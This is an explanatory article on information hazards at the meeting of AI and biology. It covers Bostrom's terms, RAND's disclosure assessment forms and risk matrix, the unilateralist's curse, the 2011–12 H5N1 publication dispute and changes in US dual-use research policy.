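# Information hazards in AI and biosecurity: deciding what to publish, share privately or withhold

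## What information hazards are and where AI-biology work produces them

An information hazard is a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. The idea matters in biosecurity, the effort to prevent the deliberate misuse of biology, because much of the work is finding out what could go wrong. If a laboratory learns how a virus might become more dangerous, vaccine makers need that knowledge. Regulators and rival companies ought to know when a company finds that its AI model gives alarming answers about biology. Attackers might want the same information, so someone has to decide what to publish, share privately or withhold.

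The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the definition in *Information Hazards* (2011), which catalogues the ways knowledge can hurt people. The paper covers only true information. In one of its plainest examples, a burglar knows where a household keeps its money and when the owners will be back, facts that would be harmless if a neighbour knew them. The paper does not try to weigh such harms against the benefits of knowledge, so it provides terms for describing them but no advice on what to publish.

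Three of these terms come up constantly in biology. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as a blueprint or a genetic sequence. An idea hazard lies in a general idea, or in mere proof that something can be done, which may be all a competent person needs. An attention hazard is the risk that discussing a topic, even without details, draws malicious actors to an idea they had overlooked. Bostrom reasons that there are countless ways of doing harm and an adversary has to search among them, so defenders who publicly agree on their worst weaknesses do part of the adversary's search. The fact that something is already in the literature therefore only partly justifies repeating it. Clumsy suppression also attracts attention. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, by his account a rather dull book, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

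Dual-use research of concern (DURC) is the official term for life-science research whose results someone could directly misapply to pose a significant threat to health, agriculture, the environment or security. It applies only to research, not to information in general. Much of biology is dual-use in the loose sense that it has good and bad applications, but "of concern" limits the term to work that an attacker would hardly need to adapt. Similarly, a textbook on metals is of some use to a burglar, but a survey of which front-door locks are easy to force would help him much more.

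The term "dual-use research of concern" has less standing in US policy than it once had. The US government's 2024 definition, quoted by the National Academies, covered results that people could misapply "with no, or only minor, modification". An executive order rescinded that policy in May 2025, and a new policy of 20 July 2026 replaces it, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a page from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office. The World Health Organization still uses the older vocabulary, for instance in *Ensuring responsible use of life sciences research*. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025), from the research institute RAND, applies the same test to information instead of research, using the term "information hazard of concern".

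The wider concept is useful because DURC rules have been narrow. *Biosecurity in an age of open science* (Smith and Sandbrink, 2022) reports that the American rules then applied only to work on 15 listed agents and toxins at federally funded institutions. Such a rule does not cover a private company's test of its own chatbot, regardless of the results.

### AI models, tests and safeguards

AI enters biology through two kinds of software. A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, handles many kinds of task, from drafting letters to explaining virology. A biological AI model, often called a biological design tool, learns from biological data to predict or design sequences, structures or functions. Roughly, the worry is that language models will explain things to people who would otherwise not understand them, and that biological models will produce new designs. These worries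 overlap, since Smith and Sandbrink also fear that openly shared computational methods will reduce the laboratory expertise needed to engineer a pathogen. In a 2026 book chapter summarised in the blog post *Biotechnology and AI* (2026), Braun, Epstein and colleagues define information hazards to include computational models as well as biological data.

A capability evaluation tests how well an AI model or system performs specified tasks, such as answering a set of difficult biology questions. An uplift study is an experiment that compares people's performance with and without access to an AI system. The two can give different results. A model that answers exam questions very well may still add little to what a person could do with a search engine and a textbook, while a model with middling exam results may be very good at helping beginners who get stuck.

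A safeguard, or guardrail, is a measure meant to stop an AI system or a DNA supplier from helping someone cause harm. For example, an AI model may refuse to answer certain questions. DNA suppliers use synthesis screening, which means checking orders and customers before producing a requested sequence. Screening matters because synthesis turns a design on a computer into physical material.

### Where the hazards arise, and who decides

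NTI, a non-profit security organisation, published the white paper *AIxBio Global Forum Structure and Goals* in 2024, while it was setting up an international forum on AI and biology. The paper lists three likely sources of information hazards: discussions and resources that identify biological hazards, concerning outputs from AI models, and details of how developers implement guardrails.

In the familiar case of biological hazards, the researcher makes the first decision. Institutions, funders, journals and governments get involved later, with unequal powers. How much help researchers get depends on where they work. In 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers*, which collects responses from eleven unnamed biosecurity experts, one expert in the government sector explained that anyone who finds a vulnerability while working on a government contract must classify it according to a written guide. In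 this expert's view, academics who make the same discovery struggle because they have no comparable guidance or safe channel.

When a model produces a concerning output, the AI developer or an outside evaluator usually knows first. The most convincing evidence that an answer is dangerous is the answer itself, so they have to decide how much of it to report and to whom, often with no journal involved. The American policy of July 2026 provides for an interagency group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet, though, as Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports, it does not outright call for a ban on using AI in hazardous biological projects.

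NTI gives two reasons why AI developers and DNA suppliers may not share details of the safeguards they build. The details can be valuable intellectual property, and they can be an information hazard. Outsiders will find it hard to tell which reason applies. The question of what to share is more pressing for anyone who finds a weakness in a safeguard. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* warns that demonstrating a weakness in synthesis screening in practice, when a theoretical account would do, may add to the hazard.

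Governments also hold back information of this kind, sometimes from the people who run the safeguards. According to another of the experts in 80,000 Hours' collection, staff who screen DNA orders can ask the government which sequences are dangerous, but the government tells them only some. The expert called this probably the strongest argument against the idea of information hazards. It is a good argument against withholding the information from screeners, but it doesn't show that withholding it from other people is a mistake.

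An international forum decides only what its own members may circulate. WHO's *Q&A on governing dual-use research* lists governments, scientists, research institutions, funders, publishers and editors among those who share responsibility. A weakness of dividing responsibility is that one party's refusal need not bind the next. Smith and Sandbrink describe this problem with preprints, articles that researchers post online before any journal has reviewed them. They cite an analysis that found 68% of preprint servers did some screening before posting. They also knew of at least one paper that one server rejected over public-health concerns and that later appeared on another.

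### What openness is good for

Smith and Sandbrink value open science because it lets other people access results, verify that the data support them, and reuse them in further work. They expect openness in most biological research to improve defence against biological threats, because drugs, vaccines and diagnostics all depend on fast, reliable science.

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes the case that gives the best evidence that secrecy can do harm. In 2013 researchers reported what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. They asked to publish without depositing the genetic sequence, and the journal agreed because no antitoxin was known to work. This sharply limited the number of laboratories that could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received the organism and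 tested it, their results contradicted the original claims about the sequence and showed that an existing antitoxin worked. Withholding the sequence had helped the error persist. This is a single case, and nobody can say what an attacker would have done with the sequence, but it shows that withholding information can undermine the risk assessment that justified withholding it.

Secrecy also damages trust, though this harm is harder to measure. Several experts, speaking anonymously to 80,000 Hours, complained that secrecy left them unable to work out what problem they were meant to be solving. One said that a small number of people had used concern about information hazards to gain considerable influence, and that their record in areas open to inspection did not justify that much trust. These are individual views, but the concern is hard to dismiss because people outside a small circle cannot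 correct a threat assessment they are not allowed to read.

Openness also affects which countries have a say in governing AI. NTI observes that a handful of mostly Western countries have led AI governance, though the consequences of misuse would almost certainly cross borders. One participant in its forum remarked that a country needs years of investment to benefit from AI but faces the risks even without investing. Governments in that position can hardly help write rules about dangers if nobody tells them what those dangers are.

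### What release can cost

A withheld result can be published later, but publication cannot be undone. This difference matters more because, as Lewis and colleagues point out, a fact may become more dangerous over time, for instance when a technique that an attacker would need becomes much cheaper. Pathogen genomes may be an example. A 2004 American advisory report recommended making all of them public on the grounds that the benefit to research outweighed the risk. One of 80,000 Hours' experts thinks wider access to DNA synthesis has since reversed that balance, and doubts that anyone can withdraw the genomes already published.

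Some dangerous-looking facts are more useful to an attacker than others. Lewis and colleagues compare a harmful project to a puzzle. A piece matters less when many others are missing, and the hardest piece to find matters most. That piece may be an experimental result, or practical know-how that scientists seldom write down.

Releasing information may also attract someone to biological weapons, even if it contains no technical detail. Lewis and colleagues give two historical examples. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan concluded that those powers thought the weapons were useful and started its own programme. Later, American worry about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start one.

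Experts disagree about how much weight this deserves. One in 80,000 Hours' collection compared biosecurity to the early 1940s, when even the fact that an atomic bomb was possible was a closely guarded secret. Another thought that lurid stories attract people, and that an honest account of the expense, the delays and the likelihood of getting caught would put them off. A third argued that people skilled enough to exploit an advance can already read the literature, and that others could do little with the idea.

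The third argument depends on who the attackers are, a question that Lewis and colleagues also work through. If the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, they probably know the easy discoveries already, and defenders lose little by discussing them. If the attackers are many and unskilled, most of them may never make even an easy discovery on their own. The expert's reasoning therefore holds only as long as few people could carry out a plan but would not have thought of it. AI tools that supply missing skill would enlarge that group, and uplift studies try to measure whether they supply enough to do so.

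### Between publishing and silence

Lewis and colleagues object to treating disclosure as a single scale from openness to secrecy. Biological knowledge has no clean boundary between safe and dangerous, it builds in small steps on what is already public, and the right degree of disclosure depends on who might use the information. Sometimes disclosing and withholding both carry risks. Disclosing more about the 2011 experiments on avian influenza would help a deliberate attacker, but disclosing less would deprive those who monitor wild strains of the signs to look for. Lewis and colleagues advise predicting which work will produce hazards before it starts, spelling out how much the information would help good and bad actors, and disclosing it in whatever way most disadvantages the bad ones.

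That leaves a range of options:

- Publish in full, which is the sensible default for most research.
- Publish in part. Smith and Sandbrink suggest redacted data, simulated data or a less risky subset, so that others can still check the analysis.
- Share with selected people. Medical databases already vet applicants and their research plans before granting access, and OpenAI at first limited access to its GPT-3 language model while it assessed the risks. Such controls can be needlessly cumbersome, and judging applicants by their institution's track record may shut out scientists from less established places.
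- Delay, for example until a treatment exists or someone has repaired a weakness.
- Withhold. Smith and Sandbrink warn that researchers with poor or fabricated data might invent a security concern to avoid scrutiny, so somebody trustworthy still has to look. Late attempts at suppression can also publicise the very thing they are meant to hide.
- Do not do the work. This requires a judgement before there is anything to publish. Smith and Sandbrink see an opening in registered reports, a format in which a journal reviews the plan of a study before it begins and could ask a biosecurity expert to read it too. The format suits research that tests a fixed hypothesis, however, and they expect the worrying projects to be mostly exploratory, with aims and methods that nobody can fully define in advance.

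## Assessing a finding before anyone releases it

Whether to publish, delay, share selectively or withhold a finding depends on how dangerous it is. RAND's Meselson Center, which works on biological threats, has developed one procedure for judging the danger. Atanda and colleagues posted it in October 2025 as a technical note, without peer review. They wrote it for the centre's own projects, which can generate hazardous information, but invite other institutions to adapt it.

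The procedure is meant to identify information hazards of concern, which Atanda and colleagues say they define in the same way as dual-use research of concern. Information qualifies only if an attacker could misapply it with little or no modification and the resulting threat would be significant, with broad potential consequences. This excludes results that an attacker could use only after years of further research and results that could help someone hurt only a single person.

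RAND's term covers only information, whereas the official definition also covers products and technologies. But RAND's term does not depend on a list of dangerous agents, so it also applies to subjects such as AI in biology. Atanda and colleagues warn that a laboratory worried about hazards from its own experiments would probably need more than this protocol.

### The two forms

The principal investigator, the scientist who leads the project, fills in the first form while writing the proposal. Part I has ten questions and typically takes under half an hour. The first question is whether the project is likely to discover a new type of information hazard, create a new instance of a known type or make an existing hazard worse. An investigator who answers "yes" or "maybe" then describes the information, the harm it might do, who could exploit it and how severe the result would be, and proposes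 precautions and a plan for dissemination. The remaining questions cover benefits, including uses of the information against the same harm and unrelated gains that would be lost if nobody did the research.

The organisation's leaders review the form alongside the proposal. They can approve the project, agree precautions with the investigator or stop the work, even if it would otherwise have been approved and funded. When a hazard looks novel, severe or hard to judge, they can convene an "independent review entity", a panel of experts from inside and outside the organisation. The panel has only an advisory role, and may recommend full publication, publication with parts removed, restricted circulation or, rarely, not doing the research at all.

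The investigator submits Part II after approval, within eight weeks of the project's start and no later than its midpoint, so a ten-week project would have a deadline in week five. It comes later because investigators often cannot tell what hazards a project will produce until they are some way into it. Part II has sixteen questions and takes about an hour. Investigators describe in more detail how novel and accessible the information is and who might use it, and they estimate four likelihoods. The last six questions cover existing defences against misuse, such as export controls, early detection and the ability to trace those responsible.

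At the end of the project, before quality assurance and publication, the investigator completes both forms again. Leaders compare the new answers with the old ones and look for hazards that nobody expected. Answering all 26 questions takes an investigator perhaps an hour and a half the first time and should take less the second, because teams can copy much of their earlier text. That is short enough that an institution could reasonably require it of everyone.

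The note is inconsistent about projects that seem harmless at the outset. One passage ends the process if the investigator answers "no" to the opening question, but another requires every approved project to complete Part II. The second, stricter rule is safer because it also covers projects whose leaders did not foresee a hazard.

Atanda and colleagues drew the questions from a literature search and consultations with RAND's experts, then tested them in a tabletop exercise and on existing RAND projects. They do not report how the tests went, so readers cannot tell from the note whether two investigators would give similar answers for the same project.

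### From answers to a recommendation

To reach a recommendation, the study team scores four of the Part II questions for likelihood and four for consequences, each from 1 to 5. It averages each set of four, converts each average into what RAND calls an "anchored" score, and looks up the two scores on a five-by-five grid. Each cell in the grid corresponds to a risk group, which has a recommended action.

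The likelihood scale comes from the American intelligence agencies. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the office that oversees those agencies, sets out seven bands of probability so that analysts who write "unlikely" all mean roughly the same thing. RAND merges the two lowest bands and the two highest, which leaves five:

| Score | Meaning | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost no chance, or very unlikely | 1–20% |
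| 2 | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| 3 | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| 4 | Likely | 55–80% |
| 5 | Very likely, or almost certain | 80–99% |

Consequence scores run from 1, a negligible impact, to 5, a catastrophic one.

The note does not state the rule for anchoring. Its appendices refer readers to separate scoring forms and to a spreadsheet that fills in the grid automatically. Some conversion is presumably necessary, because four whole-number answers often average to a fraction such as 2.75, which has no row on the grid. Rounding 2.5 up instead of down might move a project into a different risk group, so an institution defending its decision to a critic would have to show the rule as well as the scores.

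The four risk groups lead to these actions:

| Risk group | Recommended action |
|---|---|
| Low | Proceed with the research, with no further action |
| Intermediate | Proceed, but publish without hazardous information such as methods or sensitive datasets |
| High | Proceed, but release nothing publicly and share results only with selected people who need them |
| Critical | Do not conduct the research |

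RAND's worked example is a hypothetical study with an anchored likelihood score of 3, meaning a roughly even chance of harm, and an anchored consequence score of 2, meaning harm one step above negligible. These scores put the study in the intermediate group, so the team may continue its work and publish the results but should leave out the methodology and any sensitive datasets. This is a substantial restriction for a modest danger, since other scientists can hardly check a result without knowing how the team obtained it. The table doesn't list sharing the missing methods with vetted colleagues as an option at this level, though Atanda and colleagues describe the listed actions as a starting point and encourage leaders to add others.

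The recommendation not to conduct research in the critical group can come too late. The scores come from Part II, which investigators first complete after the work has begun. Most of the research should still lie ahead at that stage, and leaders can halt it. But if a project reaches the critical group only in the final assessment, leaders would have to rely on the review panel's power to advise against dissemination and on keeping the results secure.

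### What the grid hides

A five-level grid has to give very different probabilities the same score. Suppose that releasing a finding could cause $100 million of damage. The expected damage (the probability multiplied by the loss) is $10,000 at a probability of 0.01% and $1 million at 1%. Both cases get a likelihood score of 1, although the expected damage is a hundred times higher in the second. Atanda and colleagues use the same two probabilities to warn about their own matrix. The problem is larger than their example suggests, because a score of 1 covers probabilities up to 20%, where the expected damage would be $20 million, two thousand times the amount at 0.01%.

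The intelligence agencies' scale is a poor fit here. It suits an analyst who has to tell a minister whether something will probably happen. With catastrophes, the difference between a 1% chance and a 0.01% chance often matters, but ODNI's lowest band starts at 1%.

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, analyzed such grids mathematically and found that a typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. It can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. For example, suppose one project has a 19% chance of causing a loss of 90 units, another has a 21% chance of causing a loss of 40, and both losses fall in the same severity band. If the boundary between likelihood bands is 20%, the second project gets the higher likelihood score, even though its expected loss is 8.4 units and the first project's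 is 17.1.

These reversals are most common where frequent harms are mild and severe harms are rare. Harms from the misuse of biology plausibly follow this pattern. Cox found that in such cases a matrix can be "worse than useless" and lead to decisions worse than random ones. He also objected that the inputs are subjective, so two users may give the same risk opposite ratings. He concluded that people should use matrices cautiously and explain the judgements built into them, not that they should abandon them.

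RAND's averaging may also obscure a severe risk. Consequence answers of 1, 1, 1 and 5 average to 2, the same as four answers of 2. If the 5 reflects a real route to catastrophe, the average won't show it unless the anchoring rule corrects for this.

Atanda and colleagues cite Cox's criticism and advise treating the matrix as just one view of a study's risk, and the risk group as the main consideration but not the only one. They recommend especially careful judgement for unlikely but severe events. This may include calculating expected harm directly and comparing the case with others of the same kind. They point out that the matrix can place such events in the intermediate group even when they are of little concern. The matrix can also understate serious threats, which is at least as worrying. It gives a 10% chance of catastrophe the same pair of scores as a 0.01% chance, and if that pair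 falls in the intermediate group, the recommended action is the same as for the even chance of minor harm in RAND's example.

Direct calculation requires a probability, and assessors seldom have a record of past cases from which to estimate one. A biosecurity expert interviewed by 80,000 Hours said they had no good numbers for how likely malicious people are to act, and thought this might be part of the reason people disagree about dual-use work. But an assessor can still run the calculation at 0.01%, 1% and 10% and see whether the decision changes. If it does, the decision depends on the guess about probability, and leaders ought to be told so because they could not learn this from a score of 1.

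Matrices remain popular. SIPRI's *Biosecurity risk assessment in the life sciences* (2023), from a Stockholm peace research institute, includes a probability–impact matrix in its proposed toolkit. CDC's *Semi Quantitative Risk Characterization Tool user guide* (2026) provides one for staff in clinical and public health laboratories. Matrices are appealing because they are quick to use and make people state separately how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. This makes them reasonable for separating obviously harmless projects from the rest, but they are much weaker for deciding hard cases.

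### What counts as already public

An investigator who wants to publish will often argue that the information is already available. This can be a good argument, because withholding something attackers can easily read does little to stop them and may inconvenience defenders. One expert in 80,000 Hours' collection added that people independently rediscover ideas all the time, so it is hard to stop everyone from releasing a given piece of information.

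But "public" information can be anything from a newspaper headline to a remark in an obscure thesis. In the late 1970s, staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced together the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and published it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) recounts this case for a different purpose. The case also shows that turning scattered clues into a finished account can take a lot of work, which nobody else had to do once the article was published.

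Review articles and risk assessments can do something similar in biology. Another of 80,000 Hours' experts complained of colleagues who find a frightening paper and then write a second one explaining exactly how to misuse the first. Even if every fact in the second paper were already in print, it would save an attacker from having to find the first paper and work out how to misuse it.

Atanda and colleagues cite al-Qaeda's biological weapons programme as evidence that open literature can help attackers. By their account, a leader of the group started the programme in 2001 after studying Western biomedical publications, and it took its methods from peer-reviewed journals. The case shows that published methods can encourage and guide an attempt, but because the planned attack never happened, it is weak evidence that they are enough for success.

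It therefore helps to ask what a release would add for someone who can already read everything in print. It might save months of searching, show which of several conflicting reports is right, or simply give a hesitant reader confidence that the method works. If others seem likely to rediscover the finding within a year or two, withholding it gains only that much time. The delay is still worthwhile if defenders know about the problem and use the time to fix it.

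### When several groups hold the same finding

An institution can assess a finding well and still see it released, because someone else may have it too. Bostrom and colleagues use the hydrogen bomb story to illustrate what they call the unilateralist's curse. Probably only four governments knew the mechanism, and each had chosen to keep it secret. The magazine's staff published it because they believed that secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

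The unilateralist's curse arises when several parties all want to serve the common good and each can act alone. Each party estimates the net benefit of releasing the information, and some estimates are too high while others are too low. Since one party is enough to release it, the outcome depends on the highest estimate, which is likely to be too high. The group therefore releases harmful information too often, even though no member is biased.

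If N parties independently assess a harmful release, and each has probability p of wrongly judging it beneficial, the probability that all of them avoid the mistake is (1 − p)^N. The probability that at least one makes it is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N. With ten parties and a 5% chance of error each, this is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With twenty parties, it is about 64%.

Bostrom and colleagues use a simple model to derive p, the probability that a single party mistakes a harmful release for a beneficial one. Each party's estimate equals the release's true value, V, plus a random error. A harmful release has a negative V, so a party misjudges it when the error is large enough to push the estimate above zero. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, then p = 1 − F(−V). This probability is low for a disastrous release, because only a huge error would make it look beneficial, and high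 for a mildly harmful one. If the errors follow a normal distribution and V is one standard deviation below zero, a single party errs about 16% of the time, and there is roughly a 50% chance that at least one of four independent parties errs. The unilateralist's curse is therefore strongest in borderline cases, which are also the cases that careful people disagree about.

Real research groups do not judge findings fully independently. They read the same papers and share many assumptions, so their mistakes will overlap. If ten groups always made identical judgements, the chance of a wrongful release would stay at 5%. For ten real groups, the chance is probably between 5% and 40%.

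A procedure like RAND's can reduce each group's chance of error, but not the number of groups. If good internal review halved the error rate to 2.5%, the chance that at least one of the ten would wrongly release the finding would fall from 40% to about 22%. That is a worthwhile improvement, but no single institution can remove the large risk that remains.

One remedy Bostrom and colleagues discuss is for the parties to share their data and reasoning before anyone acts. This may resolve the disagreement, but the parties may not know of one another, and explaining an information hazard may itself reveal the information they disagree about releasing.

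A party can also correct its own estimate of a release's value. A sensible bidder at an auction bids less because the winner tends to be whoever overestimated the prize. Similarly, someone considering a release can suppose that everyone else has considered it and decided against it, then ask whether it still seems wise. In one version of the model, where a lone party would act on any estimate above zero, each of two parties should act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54 standard deviations of the error, and each of four only if it exceeds one standard deviation. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can do this calculation properly in practice, though it is clear enough that the threshold should be higher when several parties could act.

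Otherwise, parties can keep their own opinions but let the group decide, either by following existing laws and conventions or by holding a majority vote. American microbiologists did something close to this in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar the following year could agree on guidelines. If the parties cannot communicate, each can imagine the vote and release the information only if it believes most of the others would agree. This imagined vote seems the most useful remedy for information hazards, since nobody has to reveal anything to hold it. But it depends on guessing other people's views correctly and on deciding whose views count. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether to count only those able to act or everyone the action would affect.

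### The cost of deferring to the most cautious

Letting any one objection stop a release risks blocking worthwhile work. If each of ten reviewers can block a publication, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a worthwhile one, there is about a 40% chance that somebody will block it. Bostrom and colleagues treat such vetoes as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, so their argument does not support always letting the most cautious party decide.

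Reviewers seem to have disagreed about the risks of a report that the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience drafted with Microsoft. According to the National Academies, James Diggans said that reviewers' opinions varied widely with their own tolerance of risk, and that those with the lowest tolerance tended to have outsized influence because papers lose information until every reviewer is satisfied. He wanted a shared vocabulary and a structured framework in which reviewers would have to defend their classifications. RAND's forms could serve that purpose even where the scores are unreliable, because a reviewer would at least have to say what harm could occur, who could cause it and how likely it is.

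Publication is irreversible, so leaning somewhat towards caution is reasonable. But a mistaken refusal lasts until someone reopens the question. Setting a date to reconsider each refusal would help and would take very little effort.

Another objection to deference is that it might have kept the Pentagon Papers secret. Daniel Ellsberg leaked them, revealing how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was, but most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against him. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the unilateral acts that turned out well and forget those that did not. They add that a vote including people outside the government might have supported Ellsberg. They also concede that defiance may have been valuable when scholars were too deferential to authority, but they think science now rewards originality enough that this no longer holds.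 That is plausible for science in general but less obvious in biosecurity, where several practitioners complain of too much secrecy.

One senior practitioner told 80,000 Hours that excessive care currently causes much bigger problems than carelessness, but still keeps other people's secrets to be cooperative and trustworthy. Another expert would disclose information publicly only when absolutely necessary to reach the intended audience, and applies this even to broad categories and ways of framing a threat. A third favours publicity because governments cannot fix vulnerabilities they don't know about, and fixing them usually takes political action and money.

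These experts disagree more about how much to say in public than about procedure. Several decide what to share based on the audience. One would give national security professionals a detailed, factual account, give other biosecurity specialists a more general one, and might not mention deliberate misuse to the public at all. Another asks whether sharing is necessary to prompt action, and whether the recipient has the power to act and can be discreet. If any answer is no, that expert thinks hard before sharing. RAND's grid takes little account of audience, because outside the high-risk group its recommendations cover what to publish, not whom to tell.

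### Who checks the assessor

Under RAND's procedure, the person who wants to publish a finding also scores the danger of publishing it. Investigators may play down a hazard to protect a paper, or fail to see it because they think like biologists and not like attackers. Leaders review the answers, and the final assessment provides a second check, but it mainly compares an investigator's later answers with the same investigator's earlier ones. A hazard the investigator missed at the start could therefore easily be missed again.

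The consequence scores are especially uncertain because they depend on questions about society's ability to prevent, detect and trace misuse, which Atanda and colleagues accept may be beyond an investigator's expertise. The researchers allow "I don't know" as an answer and expect leaders to examine these questions more closely. An institution adopting the framework could ask a second person to score each project without seeing the first set of scores. Large differences would show where the judgement was unreliable, and comparing scores over time would provide the evidence about consistency that the note lacks. One expert in the 80,000 Hours interviews thought that researchers should not settle such questions among themselves, and wanted ethicists, biosecurity specialists and policy experts involved.

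The independent review panel does not fully solve this. Leaders choose when to convene it and may ignore its advice, and every decision stays inside the centre. A research institute gains prestige from striking publications and loses it from scandals, so its leaders' own interests may favour either releasing or withholding a finding. Atanda and colleagues acknowledge that self-regulation can fall short. They suggest appointing an official to monitor compliance, logging decisions with reasons, and considering whether to publish anonymised case summaries or overall statistics. They also cite a proposal for an independent authority that would give researchers routine technical help and accept incident reports without punishing those who make them, but their own framework includes no such body.

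Outside review also carries a risk, because each additional reader might pass the information on. A member of RAND's expert panel warned that once the government has a document, it is very difficult to control its further spread, even when officials are supposed to share it only with those who need it. This is a reason to use a few outside reviewers with the authority to object, rather than consult widely.

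Another weakness is that the grid leaves out benefits. It scores only likelihood and consequence, although investigators describe the benefits of their work in Part I and leaders are meant to weigh them. Suppose two findings both score 3 and 2, but one would help vaccine makers respond to an outbreak and the other would settle a minor academic dispute. The recommendation for both would be to remove the methods. Leaders may override it, but they will probably pay more attention to the risk, which they see as a number, than to the benefit, which is described in a paragraph.

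The calculation can also include benefits. Caskey, Gribble and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, an American government research centre, developed a model for choosing which dual-use projects to fund. It balances biosafety and biosecurity risks against expected benefits and available precautions, within a limited budget. However, a benefit score would be at least as subjective as a risk score, and deciding whether to fund a project differs from deciding whether to publish its methods. For publication, the relevant benefit is the value that would be lost by removing the hazardous part. Leaders could ask investigators to say in a sentence or two how much that is, rather than give it a score.

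Funders can provide an outside check because they can attach conditions before the work begins. NTI's *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity and Biosafety Risks* (2026) gives them a quick screen to set aside low-risk proposals so that they can concentrate on the rest. According to HSToday's *Nuclear Threat Initiative Issues Guidance for Funders*, the guidance covers information hazards as well as accidents and deliberate misuse, and it places the security review after the scientific one, so funders examine only proposals they already consider valuable. The screen's first question is whether the research is entirely computational, as much of the work on biological AI models would be. But NTI was still developing its guidance for those proposals, and it told funders to use their own guidelines or someone else's in the meantime.

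## Publishing dangerous research: government review, journals and tiered release

When a laboratory has assessed a finding and still wants to publish it, a funder can attach conditions to its funding, a journal can reject the paper, and a government can classify the work, though governments rarely classify university biology. For a long time, the practical choice was to print a paper in full or with parts removed. A dispute over two influenza papers in 2011 and 2012 showed how hard it is to remove details from a paper and still get them to the people who need them.

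### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but has killed roughly half of those with confirmed infections. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in the Netherlands submitted a paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in the United States submitted one to *Nature*. Each paper was about a laboratory-modified H5N1 virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in influenza research.

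The US government had helped pay for both studies, and it asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) what the journals should do. NSABB is a panel of outside experts whose advice is not binding. According to the National Academies' workshop proceedings *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), a committee responded to the anthrax letters of 2001 by identifying seven kinds of research that could make biological weapons easier to develop, and its study led the government to create the board.

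In December 2011 NSABB recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government was to find a way to give those details to scientists and health officials who needed them. The advice made sense only with both parts, because people who monitor wild viruses needed the details.

Nobody managed to build the distribution system. Officials had only a few months to write rules on who was entitled to the details, set up a way to check new applicants, and find somebody to hold the files for years. The people with the strongest claim worked in many countries, and each additional recipient made a leak more likely. American law was a further obstacle. The Freedom of Information Act might have required an agency to release documents it held. Export controls exempt openly published research but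 might have applied to details left out of the papers. Withholding the methods could therefore have made them harder to send legally to a foreign health ministry.

Participants at a WHO meeting in Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012 favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay, partly because they saw no workable way to distribute a restricted version in time. According to the National Academies, the WHO panel also cited the research's value to public health.

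NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts and new information about the risks and benefits. It now recommended publishing both papers, voting unanimously for Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The reversal is weak evidence that the board had come to think the details harmless, because the arrangement it had originally wanted was no longer available and members were in effect choosing between full publication and none. Michael Imperiale, a founding member of the board, later told the National Academies workshop that the journals, the authors and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had not followed the original recommendation.

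The Dutch government could have blocked publication, whatever the votes in Washington, by refusing Fouchier an export licence. It held that he needed one before sending his final manuscript to an American journal, because European export rules cover sensitive technical information as well as goods. Those rules exempt basic scientific research, and Fouchier thought the exemption covered him. He applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeal court set that ruling aside on procedural grounds in 2015, leaving open whether the exemption covered his work.

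At the National Academies workshop, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University concluded from the affair that sharing hazardous findings only with people who have legitimate purposes is ideal but extremely difficult in practice. She also blamed gaps in current knowledge of H5N1, which is spreading in birds and cows, on how hard it has become to study the virus. That harm is real, but it comes mainly from controls on experiments, since both papers were published in full.

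### What American policy asks of authors and journals

The US government issued its first policy on dual-use research of concern (DURC) on the day NSABB began its second review. The policy told agencies to check the research they funded for seven kinds of experiment on 15 agents and toxins. If an agency found a risk that could not be reduced in other ways, it could ask the researchers to redact their paper voluntarily, classify the work or withdraw its funding. Redaction had to be voluntary because NSDD-189, a presidential directive from 1985, makes classification the government's means of restricting the results of fundamental research. A second policy, in 2014, made universities and other institutions responsible for identifying such research and agreeing on a plan with the funder to reduce the risks. The plan covered how the scientists would communicate their results.

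Neither policy gave officials the power to edit a paper. The government's influence came from its grants and was greatest before the work began. A related system for reviewing experiments on enhanced pathogens, introduced in 2017, seems to have had little reach. According to Reason (2025), an American libertarian magazine, its panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them.

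In May 2024 the government combined the two strands of oversight in one policy, covering dual-use research of concern (DURC) and "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential". The policy defined these pathogens as those likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause moderate to severe disease or death. According to the National Academies' *Navigating the Benefits and Risks of Publishing Studies of In Silico Modeling* (2025), it also called for voluntary guidance on research done entirely on computers. Institutions had a year to prepare. According to the same report, Executive Order 14292 rescinded the policy on 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect. The order gave officials 120 days to replace it.

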